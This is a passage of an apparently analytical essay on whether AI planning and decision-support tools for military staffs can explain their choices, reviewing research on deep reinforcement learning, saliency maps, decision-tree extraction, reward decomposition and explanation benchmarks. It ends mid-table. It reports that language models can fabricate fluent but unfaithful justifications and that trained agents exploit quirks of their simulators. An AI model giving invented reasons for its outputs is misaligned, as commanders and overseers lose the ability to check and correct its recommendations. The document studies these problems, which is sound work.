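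Plummer, a former Army officer and Pentagon official, calls the lawyers' goals important but thinks the resulting investments would do more to ensure that "someone can be reasonably blamed" than to win wars. The article proposes that Congress require an assessment of operators' trust before an AI system enters production. The assessment would test whether the system works with poor communications, reduces mental load, fits with other command-post software and fails gracefully.

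These are good questions, and a program could explain itself well and still fail all four. But the article's examples of failed procurement are targeting systems too complex to field widely, logistics software that collapsed in use and radios that overheated. None of them failed because someone insisted on explanations. Adoption is also a poor measure of whether trust is deserved. And Plummer is writing about an operator deciding in the moment whether to use a tool, where the National Academies also expect explanations to matter least. For a plan made the day before, an investigator assigning blame would need largely the same reasons that the staff needs to write branch plans.

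Two research institutes put more weight on preparation and procedure than Plummer does, though neither treats explanations as the remedy. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which their units may use decision-support systems. It also recommends training operators, formally qualifying those involved in lethal operations, and regularly certifying units. Each unit would have a "Responsible AI Officer" to record errors and harms. These measures would help commanders learn when the software fails. Plummer might see them as more compliance work, though most of that work would happen inside the units that use the software.

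In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that solving interpretability would not by itself secure trust. Commanders also have to trust a system's purpose, inputs and outputs, and the organization around it, which they consider the hardest part. They want armed forces to change their headquarters, training and careers, and want commanders to understand the AI systems they work with well enough to challenge them. Commanders would still need some explanation to do this, since an officer can hardly challenge a recommendation without knowing what it is based on.

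Language models would make it easy to comply with a rule requiring a reason for every recommendation. But CSET warns that these models can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept bad recommendations, so a headquarters could comply fully and become worse at catching a bad plan. The rule would therefore also need a test of whether the stated reasons reflect how the model produced its recommendation. Directive 3000.09 tells Pentagon officials to turn the ethical principles into "concrete, testable requirements", but it does not supply such a test.

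## Why is a plan learned by deep reinforcement learning hard to justify?

A search planner could pass a test of whether its stated reasons are its real ones, because it plans with facts that people have written down. Its model lists each action's preconditions (what the action requires) and effects (what it changes). If an officer asks why the engineers at the river move at midnight, the program can trace the move to "cross the bridge", which requires a finished bridge, and "build the bridge" produces one.

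The written model also helps once the operation begins. Fox and colleagues describe software that collects the facts a plan depends on, such as an open road between two points, and checks them against incoming reports. If the road closes, the software can report which fact no longer holds and that the plan needs review. A policy trained by deep reinforcement learning may choose better actions than the planner, but it contains no list of what each action requires or what it is meant to achieve.

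### When the commander's map is out of date

A good plan can look wrong to a commander who has different information from the program that produced it. Suppose the program has a report that a landslide has blocked the southern track, but the commander's map still shows the track as open. To understand why the plan avoids the track, the commander needs to know about the landslide and very little else.

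*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) treats explanation as correcting the user's model. The planner looks for changes to the user's model that would make its plan the best one there too, and a minimal explanation uses as few changes as possible. The team first asked 22 people to explain a robot's routes by marking up a teammate's faulty map. Most of those with no length limit marked every difference between the maps, while most of those told to be brief marked only the differences that mattered to the route.

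In a second study, 27 people played the commander in a mock search and rescue. Their maps predated the disaster, and a robot inside the building proposed routes. Participants scored 50 points for correctly judging whether a route was the best or merely workable, and lost 20 for a wrong answer and 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for explanations usually judged correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. The researchers had warned them about impossible routes but never showed them one, so the study doesn't show whether they would have kept that trust after seeing a bad plan, or whether it would have led them to accept one.

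The robot could also avoid explaining its route by choosing the one the commander expected. Such routes averaged 16 units, where lower is better. The robot's best routes averaged 5.5 but took about two and a half map corrections to explain. Insisting on plans that look sensible from the start can therefore lead to much worse routes. But reconciliation works only if the program's model and the commander's use the same terms, such as "rubble here", and a learned policy has no such map to compare.

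### What the network learns

Suppose the reward in training is one point for taking the crossing. At each step the agent, the program in training, observes the situation, acts and receives a reward, which is usually zero. Training aims to maximize the discounted return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) set γ to 0.99 for the agents they trained themselves. At that setting, a reward 200 steps away counts for about 13% as much as the same reward now, because 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.13.

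A value function gives the expected return from a situation if the agent follows its policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the optimal policy as the one that maximizes this value. A Q-value is the expected return if the agent takes a particular action first and then follows its policy. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a Q-value for every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

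Suppose the network rates "go north" at 0.60. The agent tries it, earns nothing yet, and reaches a situation in which the network rates the best next action at 0.70. Discounting 0.70 by 1% for the one-step delay gives 0.693, so training moves the estimate for "go north" slightly toward 0.693. Over millions of these corrections, the results of late events come to affect the estimates for early decisions. The final estimate reflects thousands of simulated battles, but it doesn't show which events, such as an ambush or a late bridge, raised or lowered it. Other algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely when it turns out better than expected, but they don't record the causes either.

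A DQN agent is designed to take the action with the highest estimated return, so "because its expected return is higher" applies to its worst decisions as well as its best. That makes it a poor answer to a commander who asks why the agent chose an action.

The number can also depend on a discount factor that nobody at headquarters chose. Suppose each step is one minute, the discount factor is 0.99 per step, and the only reward is for taking the crossing. The northern route takes 100 steps and the southern one takes 340. With a 70 percent chance of success, north is worth 0.7 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.26. South, at 60 percent, is worth about 0.02. Almost all of that gap comes from the discount. North would still score higher if it had a 10 percent chance of success and south were certain to succeed. A commander who only has to be across by dawn would reject that reasoning, but would first have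 to know about the discount. Developers can fix the problem by using longer steps or a discount factor closer to 1, provided they notice it.

### Why the network's contents do not read as reasons

An engineer can inspect every number in the network, but few correspond to anything an officer has a word for. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a formula for rent. In the simple version, rent is 2.1 times the floor area plus 0.6 times the number of bedrooms plus 500, so it is easy to see that a bigger apartment costs more. The second version combines area and bedrooms into two intermediate quantities, then computes the rent from those. Multiplying it out shows that rent now falls as area rises, which is hard to see from the formula as written. A deep network may have millions of intermediate quantities, and there is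 no reason to expect any of them to represent a judgment such as "the ridge dominates the road".

The reason for a military action also tends to be a benefit that comes much later. Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Domain-Level Explainability* that a decisive move may look like a mistake until that benefit appears. To illustrate the scale, they cite OpenAI's agents for the video game Dota 2, which faced up to 80,000 turns in a match and up to 170,000 possible actions on each turn. A policy picks one action at a time from the current situation, so it may send engineers forward at midnight to build a bridge without storing anywhere that the bridge is needed at dawn.

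Many agents learn by self-play, practicing against copies of themselves, so the best action may depend on that opponent's habits. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), two agents trained against each other in a simple game of capturing territory. After 8,000 games, one of them beat a randomly moving opponent 73.5 percent of the time. By 12,000 games that had fallen to 21.6 percent, but its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50 percent and so did not reveal the decline. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that even Go programs far stronger than any human lose to unusual strategies, and suspect that self-play is the cause. One common remedy, described in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to keep a pool of past opponents and practice more often against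 the difficult ones. Without a remedy like this, the real reason a plan goes north might be that the simulated enemy always responds badly to that move.

A policy does not state what causes what, though it may contain more knowledge than it states. Researchers use the term "world model" loosely, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) complains. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. They proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have such a model encoded in its policy. They recover it by offering the agent two goals that exclude each other and inferring from its action which one is more achievable. For an event with probability p, the error is at most

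√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the number of successive subgoals the agent can handle and δ is its failure rate relative to a perfect agent. With p at 0.7, n at 50 and δ at 0.1, the estimate is within about 10 percentage points.

This is a real argument against the view that learned agents contain nothing to explain, but it covers only agents that accept different goals, so it would not apply to a program trained for a single reward. The original proof also assumes that the agent sees everything, which no commander does, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with incomplete information. The recovered model may show that smoke on the ridge and silence from the guns there occur together without showing that the smoke caused the silence. Richens and colleagues also stress that they proved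 that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### What a strategist would ask for

Andrulis and colleagues argue that experts need explanations in their own field's terms, and borrow four requirements from scenario planning, a method businesses use to prepare for several possible futures. An explanation should project future events, including the opponent's actions. It should also answer hypothetical questions, describe the risks, and indicate how well the model fits the present situation.

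A single expected return meets none of these. If the program predicts average casualties of 12 percent on the northern route, the battalion might lose 12 percent every time, or 5 percent nine times in ten and 75 percent the tenth time. Many commanders would accept the first risk and refuse the second. Developers could get projections and a range of outcomes by running the policy repeatedly in a simulator, and could change the enemy's strength to answer a hypothetical. The quality of the results would depend on the simulator and on how well the policy behaves in the changed situation.

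In a position paper without an experiment, Andrulis and colleagues doubt that a simplified copy of a superhuman strategy would preserve what made it good. They want strategies to be robust as well as explained, since a clear account of a fragile strategy gives little reason to follow it. The hypothetical questions exposed this kind of fragility.

### The agent that seemed to dodge

Druce and colleagues worked on DARPA's Explainable AI program and wanted to explain a game-playing agent by asking what it would have done in slightly different circumstances. They chose the 1980s video game Amidar because it involved enough strategy. The player runs along the lines of a grid, earns points by covering each segment for the first time, and loses a life by touching an enemy.

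The team trained a DQN agent until it regularly finished all or most of the first level. The agent appeared to play with some cunning, heading toward an enemy and turning down a side street at the last moment. The team hoped to produce explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and would have kept going straight if the enemy had not been there".

The explanations made no sense. The agent did not react consistently when the team changed the circumstances. After a long search for bugs in their explanation software, the researchers began to suspect that the problem was the agent. They removed some or all of the enemies, marked patches of the board as already covered, and moved the player to a different starting point, and the agent's score fell sharply every time. It had memorized good actions for the situations it usually met and had learned no general rule for others. The team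 compared it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and would not know what to do in an unscripted scene.

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, helps explain how this could happen. In the game Amidar, the player always starts in the same place and the enemies follow a fixed timetable, so a memorized route works. Filling in a single segment before the game began cut the agent's reward to about a tenth. When the researchers altered the board or moved the player, the agent mostly stood still and often finished without covering a single segment.

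The altered games were not much harder. Agents that trained with segments already filled earned 77 percent of the normal reward, and those that trained from random starting points earned 90 percent. The test without some of the enemies is weaker evidence, because even an agent that trained that way earned only 14 percent. Witty and colleagues also found that the network's value estimates were consistently too high in unfamiliar situations. A commander looking at those estimates would have seen confidence in situations where Andrulis and colleagues want a warning.

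### Hidden reasons and missing ones

A better explanation method could not have found a general reason for the Amidar agent's actions, because the agent had none. Other agents do have reasons, but they are hard to extract. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Simple classifiers trained on the network's internal activity could predict which way the agent would later push a box off each square. Joined together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the agent had extra time before moving.

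The team then changed the agent's internal activity to favor a longer route. This worked up to 98.8 percent of the time in puzzles about the agent's own path and up to 80.6 percent of the time in puzzles about a box's path. Changes in random directions succeeded far less often, which is strong evidence that the plans guided the agent's behavior. But the researchers had to guess in advance which concepts to look for, and they were studying a small puzzle with no opponent and no hidden information. Guessing how a network might encode "fix the enemy north of the objective" would be much harder.

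An agent can also act consistently for a bad reason. In the tennis-like game Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball, and Blüml and colleagues describe agents that learned to judge the ball's height from that paddle. When the researchers made the opponent stand still as the ball came back, a DQN agent that had been winning by 19 points lost by 15. A true explanation of the agent's behavior would help a user know when to expect failure.

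A staff can look for these problems without examining the network's internals. It can take an enemy company off the ridge, move the start line by 200 meters, or have officers play the enemy in place of the simulation, and watch what the program recommends. If the recommendations change in sensible ways across many cases, the program has probably learned something worth extracting. If they change at random, the staff should distrust any fluent explanation that comes with them.

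### Which agents generalize

Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of deep agent on altered versions of 17 Atari games and found large drops in performance in all of them. On Amidar, a DQN agent's score fell from 867 to 71 when the player's figure became a paint roller. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice, human players did better on the altered version in 13 of 15 games. The IMPALA agent kept a superhuman average, although its score more than halved in 10 of the 15 games. Agents that used small decision trees and received a list of objects instead of pixels lost the least, about 20 percent overall.

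All these agents had trained on one version of each game, and variety in training seems to matter a great deal. Witty and colleagues nearly doubled their agent's reward in altered games by starting each training game with 50 random moves, whereas longer training made the agent slightly worse. Druce and colleagues trained agents on 10,000 variants of a platform game. The agent trained with PPO could then handle 90 percent of new variants, and the one trained with DQN 80 percent. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) reported a single policy, trained on many racetracks, that without further training flew a real drone around tracks it had never seen.

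The kind of brittleness seen in Amidar is therefore avoidable, and a program trained on many rivers and ridges is more likely to make choices that rest on general reasons. But a planning program would also have to face unfamiliar opponents who adapt to beat it, which a drone's racetrack does not do. The Go programs still failed against unfamiliar opponents after Tseng and colleagues had tried three defenses.

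## Which methods explain such an agent afterwards, and are their explanations true?

Even if a learned program has general reasons for its choices, a staff cannot use them until someone extracts them from the network. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviewed more than 250 papers on making such agents understandable. It counted 176 works that describe an agent's whole policy, 90 that explain a single action, and only 13 that explain a sequence of actions. A course of action is a sequence, so a military staff would mostly have to adapt tools built for other purposes. Researchers tested many of these tools on video games, where they could change the game and see whether an explanation still held.

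### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the picture that the agent receives, marking the parts that affected its decision. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a well-known version:

1. Give the network a frame of the game and record its raw score for each action.
2. Blur a small patch of the frame, so that a ball inside it no longer has a clear position.
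3. Give the network the blurred frame and record the new scores.
4. Calculate how far the scores moved, and color the patch accordingly.
5. Repeat for patches across the frame, at intervals of five pixels.

The saliency of a patch is

S = ½ Σ (z − z′)²

where z is an action's score with the frame intact, z′ is its score with the patch blurred, and the sum covers all the actions.

Suppose a program scores north at 2 and south at 1. If blurring the ridge changes the scores to 1 and 2, the choice switches to south, and the ridge gets a saliency of ½(1 + 1) = 1. If blurring a supply depot instead raises the scores to 3 and 2, north still leads by the same margin, but the depot also gets a saliency of 1. The saliency map would color both places equally and would not show whether the ridge counted for or against the northern route.

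Saliency maps can still expose real faults. Greydanus and colleagues used one to examine an agent that beat the built-in opponent at Pong more than 95 percent of the time. The map suggested that, as the ball approached, the agent's choice depended almost entirely on the position of its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent, which had seemed to win by luring the opponent's paddle low and then aiming high, had learned a precise series of moves that worked only because that opponent was predictable.

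They also ran a test in which they knew the right answer. They added pixels to the top of the screen that gave away an expert player's next move, and trained some agents with these hints and others with random pixels in the same place. The two kinds of agent looked alike when playing, but the maps clearly showed which ones relied on the hints. After seeing the maps, 18 of 31 students picked the sounder agent, compared with 11 before.

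### Does the map describe the network?

A saliency map can look right without depending on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several kinds on networks that classify images. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, and redrew the map each time. A map that describes what the network learned should change as those weights are replaced. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps did not change. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes in a picture without using the network. Plain gradient maps, which measure how the network's output responds to tiny changes in each pixel, did change, and so did ordinary GradCAM maps.

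In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks to memorize them. The Guided Backpropagation map for a handwritten zero still marked most of the digit as relevant, although the network had learned nothing useful about zeros. A map that outlined ridges and roads in this way would look sensible to an officer regardless of what the planning program had learned.

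*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much such a failure proves. It tested methods on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that Guided Backpropagation passed the weight test, as did plain gradients. Failing on one set of images therefore doesn't rule out a method for all others. Passing is also weak evidence, since a map can depend on the network and still describe it badly.

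Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied the weight test to reinforcement learning. They compared five methods on DQN agents, using 1,000 frames from each of four games. Most of the maps depended on the learned weights. The exception was the method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps changed little when the researchers scrambled the output layer, the part of the network closest to the decision. Huber and colleagues traced this to the method's formula, which adds up changes in every action's score, including changes that don't affect the choice, like those at the supply depot. Measuring only the chosen action's score largely fixed the problem.

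They also checked whether the marked pixels mattered. They covered the whole frame with black or random noise, uncovered 84 pixels at a time in order of supposed importance, and measured how quickly the agent's preference for its original action returned. No method did well on every version of the test. When the covering was noise, randomly generated maps beat all the methods in two of the four games. Two methods improved when the researchers changed how they hid pixels while drawing the maps, but these versions did about as badly as random maps when the covering was black.

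The best method also depended on what the researchers wanted to explain. SARFA was best at finding what made the agent prefer one action to another. Occlusion Sensitivity, which covers patches with a solid color, was best at finding what made the whole situation look promising, such as a high score on the screen. A commander who asks "why north?" wants to know why the agent preferred north, but could easily receive a map of what made the situation look promising.

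### Do people read the maps correctly?

Even if a saliency map marks the right pixels, someone has to interpret them. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about learned agents that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three came with any further experiment. The researchers then tested three claims of their own, using versions of Atari games in which they could move or change individual objects. They checked whether the map changed as expected.

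One test used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the maps light up around it. The researchers shifted the bricks sideways to test whether this meant the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If it had, the bright area should have followed the tunnel. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right.

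The other two came from Amidar, the game in which Druce and colleagues' agent seemed to dodge its enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers. The score's brightness followed a similar pattern each time, but the agent's performance fell by different amounts, so the map did not show how much the score mattered. Enemies near the player had also looked brighter, but measurements on 1,000 frames found no consistent relationship between brightness and distance, and moving the enemies closer made almost no difference.

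Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find ideas worth testing. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers still use them in roughly this way with learned agents, and it tries to turn them into a more systematic measurement. If the map highlights the ridge, an officer has a good reason to remove the enemy from the ridge in the input and run the program again. It would be a mistake to present the map in a briefing as the reason for the plan.

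### Copying the network into a decision tree

Another approach is to train a simple model to imitate the network and then read the simple model. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, do this with an algorithm called VIPER, which produces a decision tree:

1. Play the game and record the situations that come up. The network plays the first round, and the latest tree plays each later one.
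2. Record what the network would do in each of those situations.
3. Add the new examples to the old ones, and draw a sample that favors situations where a mistake would be costly.
4. Train a new tree on the sample, and return to the first step.

VIPER has the tree play during training because the tree's mistakes lead to situations the network would never have reached, and the tree needs examples of how to recover from them. After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best.

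The weight of a situation s in the sample is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the network's estimate of the situation's value and min Q(s, a) is its estimate for the worst available action. If the network rates a situation at 0.60 and its worst action at 0.58, the weight is 0.02, and the tree can afford to get it wrong. If the worst action rates 0.10, the weight is 0.50 and the example is 25 times as likely to enter the sample.

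The usual measure of how well a copy matches its original is fidelity, the share of situations in which the two choose the same action:

fidelity = matching choices ÷ situations tested

*xSRL* (2024) uses this measure for explanations in the form of a graph. A tree that matched the planning program in 980 of 1,000 situations would have a fidelity of 98 percent, but the 20 mismatches might all concern when to commit the reserve. In a small problem that Bastani and colleagues construct, one policy copies the expert almost everywhere but earns no reward because it goes wrong at the decisive point, while another differs from the expert far more often and earns nearly the maximum. A staff should therefore ask for the fidelity at critical decisions as well as the overall figure.

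A bigger tree can usually match the network more closely but is harder to read. VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes, about a tenth of the size of those from DAgger, an earlier method that ignores how serious a mistake is. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are still not the best possible compromise between size and performance. A balanced tree of 999 nodes has 500 endpoints, each about nine questions from the top, so an officer could follow the questions behind one decision but could not keep all the endpoints in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly objects that a computer can always list the rules behind a deep tree's choice, but people cannot work through the tree themselves.

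The questions in the tree also have to mean something to the person reading it. Bastani and colleagues gave their Pong tree quantities such as the ball's position instead of raw pixels. A planning program would probably take a list of units and positions as input, which would help keep the questions meaningful. It would also have to direct many units at once, and *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to several agents acting together.

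Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, object in principle to explaining one model with another. If the second model were completely faithful, they argue, the first would no longer be a black box and would need no explanation. Otherwise, the second model is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This does not seem a strong enough reason to give up on copies, because a staff can measure how often and in which situations a copy differs from the original. But the argument does identify a gap in the fidelity measure, which would count a match even if a tree chose north because the road is fast and the network chose north because the simulated enemy was weak there.

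The best answer to this objection is to discard the network and use the tree. The tree then makes the decisions, so its branches are a true account of how it makes them. Bastani and colleagues' trees earned perfect scores in Pong, in a simplified version of Pong and in the task of balancing a pole on a cart. The researchers could also prove things about the trees that are very hard to prove about networks. In the simplified Pong, their software found a case in which the tree would lose, and after they lengthened the paddle slightly, they could prove that it would never lose.

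War is much harder than balancing a pole, so results from three small tasks do little to answer the doubts that Andrulis and colleagues raised about simplified copies. A staff could resolve those doubts for a particular program by playing the tree and the network against the same opponents. If the tree did nearly as well, many commanders would sensibly prefer it. If it did much worse, the tree would lack whatever made the network strong, and so would any explanation based on it.

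### Splitting the reward

Saliency maps and trees do not show what the program expects to gain from going north or what it is prepared to give up. Reward decomposition does. Designers split the reward into named parts, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each. It then chooses the action with the highest sum, as *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) describes for a robot. At the crossing, the sum might be

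Q(s, a) = Q_objective(s, a) + Q_losses(s, a) + Q_delay(s, a)

Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019), whose work Saulières summarizes, proposed two ways to present the result. One, the reward difference explanation, subtracts one action's values from another's, part by part. The last column below shows these differences for invented values.

| Part of the reward | North | South | North minus south |
|---|---|---|---|
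| Taking the objective | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| Losses | −30 | −12 | −18 |
| Delay | −5 | −18 | +13 |
| **Total** | **25** | **20** | **+5** |

A minimal sufficient explanation gives the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. North's only disadvantage is 18 points of extra losses. Its better chance of taking the objective is worth 10 points and its shorter delay is worth 13, so neither is enough alone, but together they come to 23. The explanation of why the program prefers north therefore has to include both. When the reward has only three parts, this saves the commander little reading, but it would help if there were a dozen.

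The commander can also use the numbers to dispute the program's priorities. If losses counted 30 percent more, they would take 39 points off north's total and 15.6 off south's. North would fall to 16 and south to 16.4, so the southern plan would score higher. This is only a rough check, because a program trained with a heavier penalty for losses might choose different actions throughout the battle.

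This explanation has a strong claim to be faithful, because the agent does choose by adding up these numbers. But the numbers are the agent's estimates, and they may be wrong. If the simulated enemy always held the north lightly, the true figure for northern losses might be −45 instead of −30, which would cut north's total to 10, below south's 20. The commander could not detect this error from the table. Underestimating these losses by more than five points would make north the wrong choice.

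Like any Q-value, the estimate of 30 points of losses in the north does not show which fight causes them. The estimates must also assume the same later actions. If the figure for losses assumed a cautious advance and the figure for delay assumed a reckless one, the total would describe an impossible battle. Designers also have to build the parts in before training, so a headquarters could not add them to a finished program without retraining it.

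### Causal models

A causal model can show how going north leads to the expected losses or gains. Madumal and colleagues (2020) use a diagram that shows which variables affect which others, with the agent's actions attached to the links. To explain an action, the software follows the links from the action to the reward. At the crossing, it might report that shelling the ridge suppresses the enemy's guns, which opens the road and lets the lead company reach the river. To explain why the agent did not do something else, the software compares the chain for the chosen action with the chain for the alternative. Saulières notes that Madumal and colleagues drew their diagram by hand, while some later researchers had software learn one from the agent's experience.

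This is one of the few lines of work with a direct military connection. Tim Miller, one of Madumal's co-authors, led research funded by Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group on presenting an AI system's decision-making to commanders. The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions* reports that people allocated resources better with the help of an AI planner, and trusted it more, when they received explanations. Both effects would be possible even if the explanations did not match what produced the planner's choices.

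With a learned agent, that mismatch is the main risk. The diagram describes how the world works, so a chain through it can be correct about the world even if it had no influence on the network. A diagram of Amidar in which enemies threaten the player could easily have produced the false explanation that Druce and colleagues had hoped for. A hand-drawn diagram also cannot reveal a cause that its designer left out, such as a simulator quirk that the agent had learned to exploit.

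### Counterfactual states

A counterfactual state is a situation close to the real one in which the agent would have acted differently. For the crossing, it might be the same map with a second enemy company on the ridge, in which case the program would have chosen south. Such an example suits a commander who asks "why not south?", and may also show what to watch for before the attack.

Olson and colleagues generate such states as pictures. One network compresses a frame of the game and strips out the information related to the agent's choice, and another learns to rebuild the frame from the compressed version plus the choice. Giving the second network a different choice produces an altered frame. Saulières describes a failure in Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent moved right and the generated frame was supposed to show when it would move left, but Ms. Pac-Man was missing from the frame. A later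 method produced a frame that showed at least part of her.

A staff can check a counterfactual, such as "it would have gone south with a second company on the ridge", by giving the altered situation to the program. If the program now chooses south, the counterfactual is true. It may still be useless, because the situation could be impossible or extremely unlikely. Many other changes might also have the same effect, and the commander may care more about those.

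### Summaries of key moments

HIGHLIGHTS (Amir and Amir, 2018) summarizes an agent's behavior in short clips. It ranks moments by the gap between the agent's Q-values for its best and worst actions, then shows the highest-ranked ones. VIPER uses essentially the same gap as a weight when it picks training examples. For a planning program, the clips might show the artillery opening fire and the lead company reaching the bridge.

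Every clip shows something the agent actually did, but the selection depends on the agent's estimates. If the agent has not learned that a flooded river is dangerous, its estimates for good and bad actions there will differ little, and the summary will leave the flood out. The clips may also be repetitive. When tuning their saliency maps, Huber and colleagues used a version that favors variety to choose ten frames to represent 1,000. When they required little variety, the ten frames represented the game worse than ten random ones. The setting that required the most variety gave the best results.

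### Testing explanations on the agent

A common test of an explanation, described in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to remove whatever the explanation marks as critical and see whether the agent's performance drops. But a drop is hard to interpret, since the agent may do badly simply because it has never seen an input like the altered one. A more demanding test is whether someone who has read the explanation can predict what the agent will do in a new situation.

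In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of this kind around Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. They trained three agents with different rewards, so that one sought diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. Two agents could take the same action in the same situation for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game was not enough to explain them. For each of 41 scenarios, a language model read an explanation and wrote five predictions of the form "if we change this, the agent will do that". An explanation's faithfulness score was the share of these predictions that proved correct when the researchers made each change and ran the agent.

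Most explanations scored poorly. A dashboard that displayed the output of tools such as SHAP and HIGHLIGHTS scored 0.20. A language model that used those tools to write an explanation scored 0.17, although its answers scored 0.99 for fluency. Asking the model to reconsider its draft raised the score only to 0.18.

Kim and colleagues did better by testing each claim before showing it to the user. To test a claim that the agent made a stone pickaxe in order to gather iron, their system could remove the iron and run the agent again. If the agent still made the pickaxe, the system dropped or rewrote the claim. Explanations tested this way scored 0.46. When the same model rewrote the same draft without the tests, the score barely improved, so the gain came from the tests.

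Even so, more than half of the predictions were wrong. The score also does not measure the share of true statements in an explanation, because each explanation was tested on its own set of predictions, and one that made simpler claims may have had an easier test. Kim and colleagues used one game and one family of language models, and they did not check whether people could predict the agents any better.

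They also found that familiar subjects can make an explanation look more faithful than it is. On three well-known data sets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, a language model with no explanation tools scored 0.74, higher than every method with them. It could apparently predict what a sensible model would do. A language model trained on military doctrine could do the same for a planning program, and its explanations would be wrong where the program departed from doctrine.

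| Method | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation maps | Randomize the weights of an image classifier | Failed in the original test, passed a modified one |
| Blur-based maps of Greydanus and colleagues | Randomize the weights of an Atari agent | Weak on the output layer until Huber and colleagues changed the formula |
| Five kinds of saliency map | Uncover the most important pixels first | None did well on every version |
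| Claims based on saliency maps | Move or change objects in the game | Three out of three failed |
| VIPER decision trees | Play in place of the network | Perfect scores on three small tasks |
| Language model using explanation tools | Predict the agent's next action | 0.17 |
| The same, with each claim tested on the agent | Predict the agent's next action | 0.46 |

The table has gaps because researchers seldom run the same test on different methods. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places clearly in the field, only 55 compare their method's explanations with another's, and only 55 include a user study. Reward decomposition is partly true by design because the agent acts on the sum of the separate values, and so are counterfactual states, because anyone can run the agent on the altered situation. None of these results comes from a program that plans military operations.

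The most useful explanations for a headquarters are probably those it can check by running the program again. To do this, the staff must be able to edit the situation and rerun the program as often as they like. A vendor may not provide this access, for example if its product delivers only a finished plan with a paragraph of reasons.

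## What did DARPA's Explainable AI program find?

Staff at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed more than 18,000 papers and found that many of those claiming to make AI explainable to humans had not tested the claim on people. DARPA's Explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021, paid research teams to run such tests, and about 12,700 people took part.

The teams found that explanations can teach people when a flawed agent will fail, at least when people also get time and help to study the explanations. The teams learned much less about whether people would accept advice from an agent that performed better than they did.

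### The call for proposals

David Gunning, who created the program, presented it to prospective bidders in August 2016 in slides titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The program's intended user depends on a system's decisions or recommendations and needs to know the reasons for them. DARPA wanted machine-learning techniques that stayed accurate while letting this user "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the system, so the goal was calibrated trust.

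A chart in the slides showed a trade-off between accuracy and transparency. Gunning labeled it "notional", meaning that it illustrated an assumption, not measurements. DARPA proposed three ways to avoid the trade-off. Researchers could change deep networks to learn features people understand, develop better models that are interpretable from the start, or experiment on a black-box model to infer a simpler model of it.

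The program had three technical areas: building explainable systems, studying the psychology of explanation, and evaluating the results. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha list eleven teams in the first area. These teams worked on two kinds of problem.

| Track | What the user had to decide | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Data analytics | Which of the software's findings to report or pursue | SRI International, Raytheon BBN, UT Dallas, Texas A&M, Rutgers |
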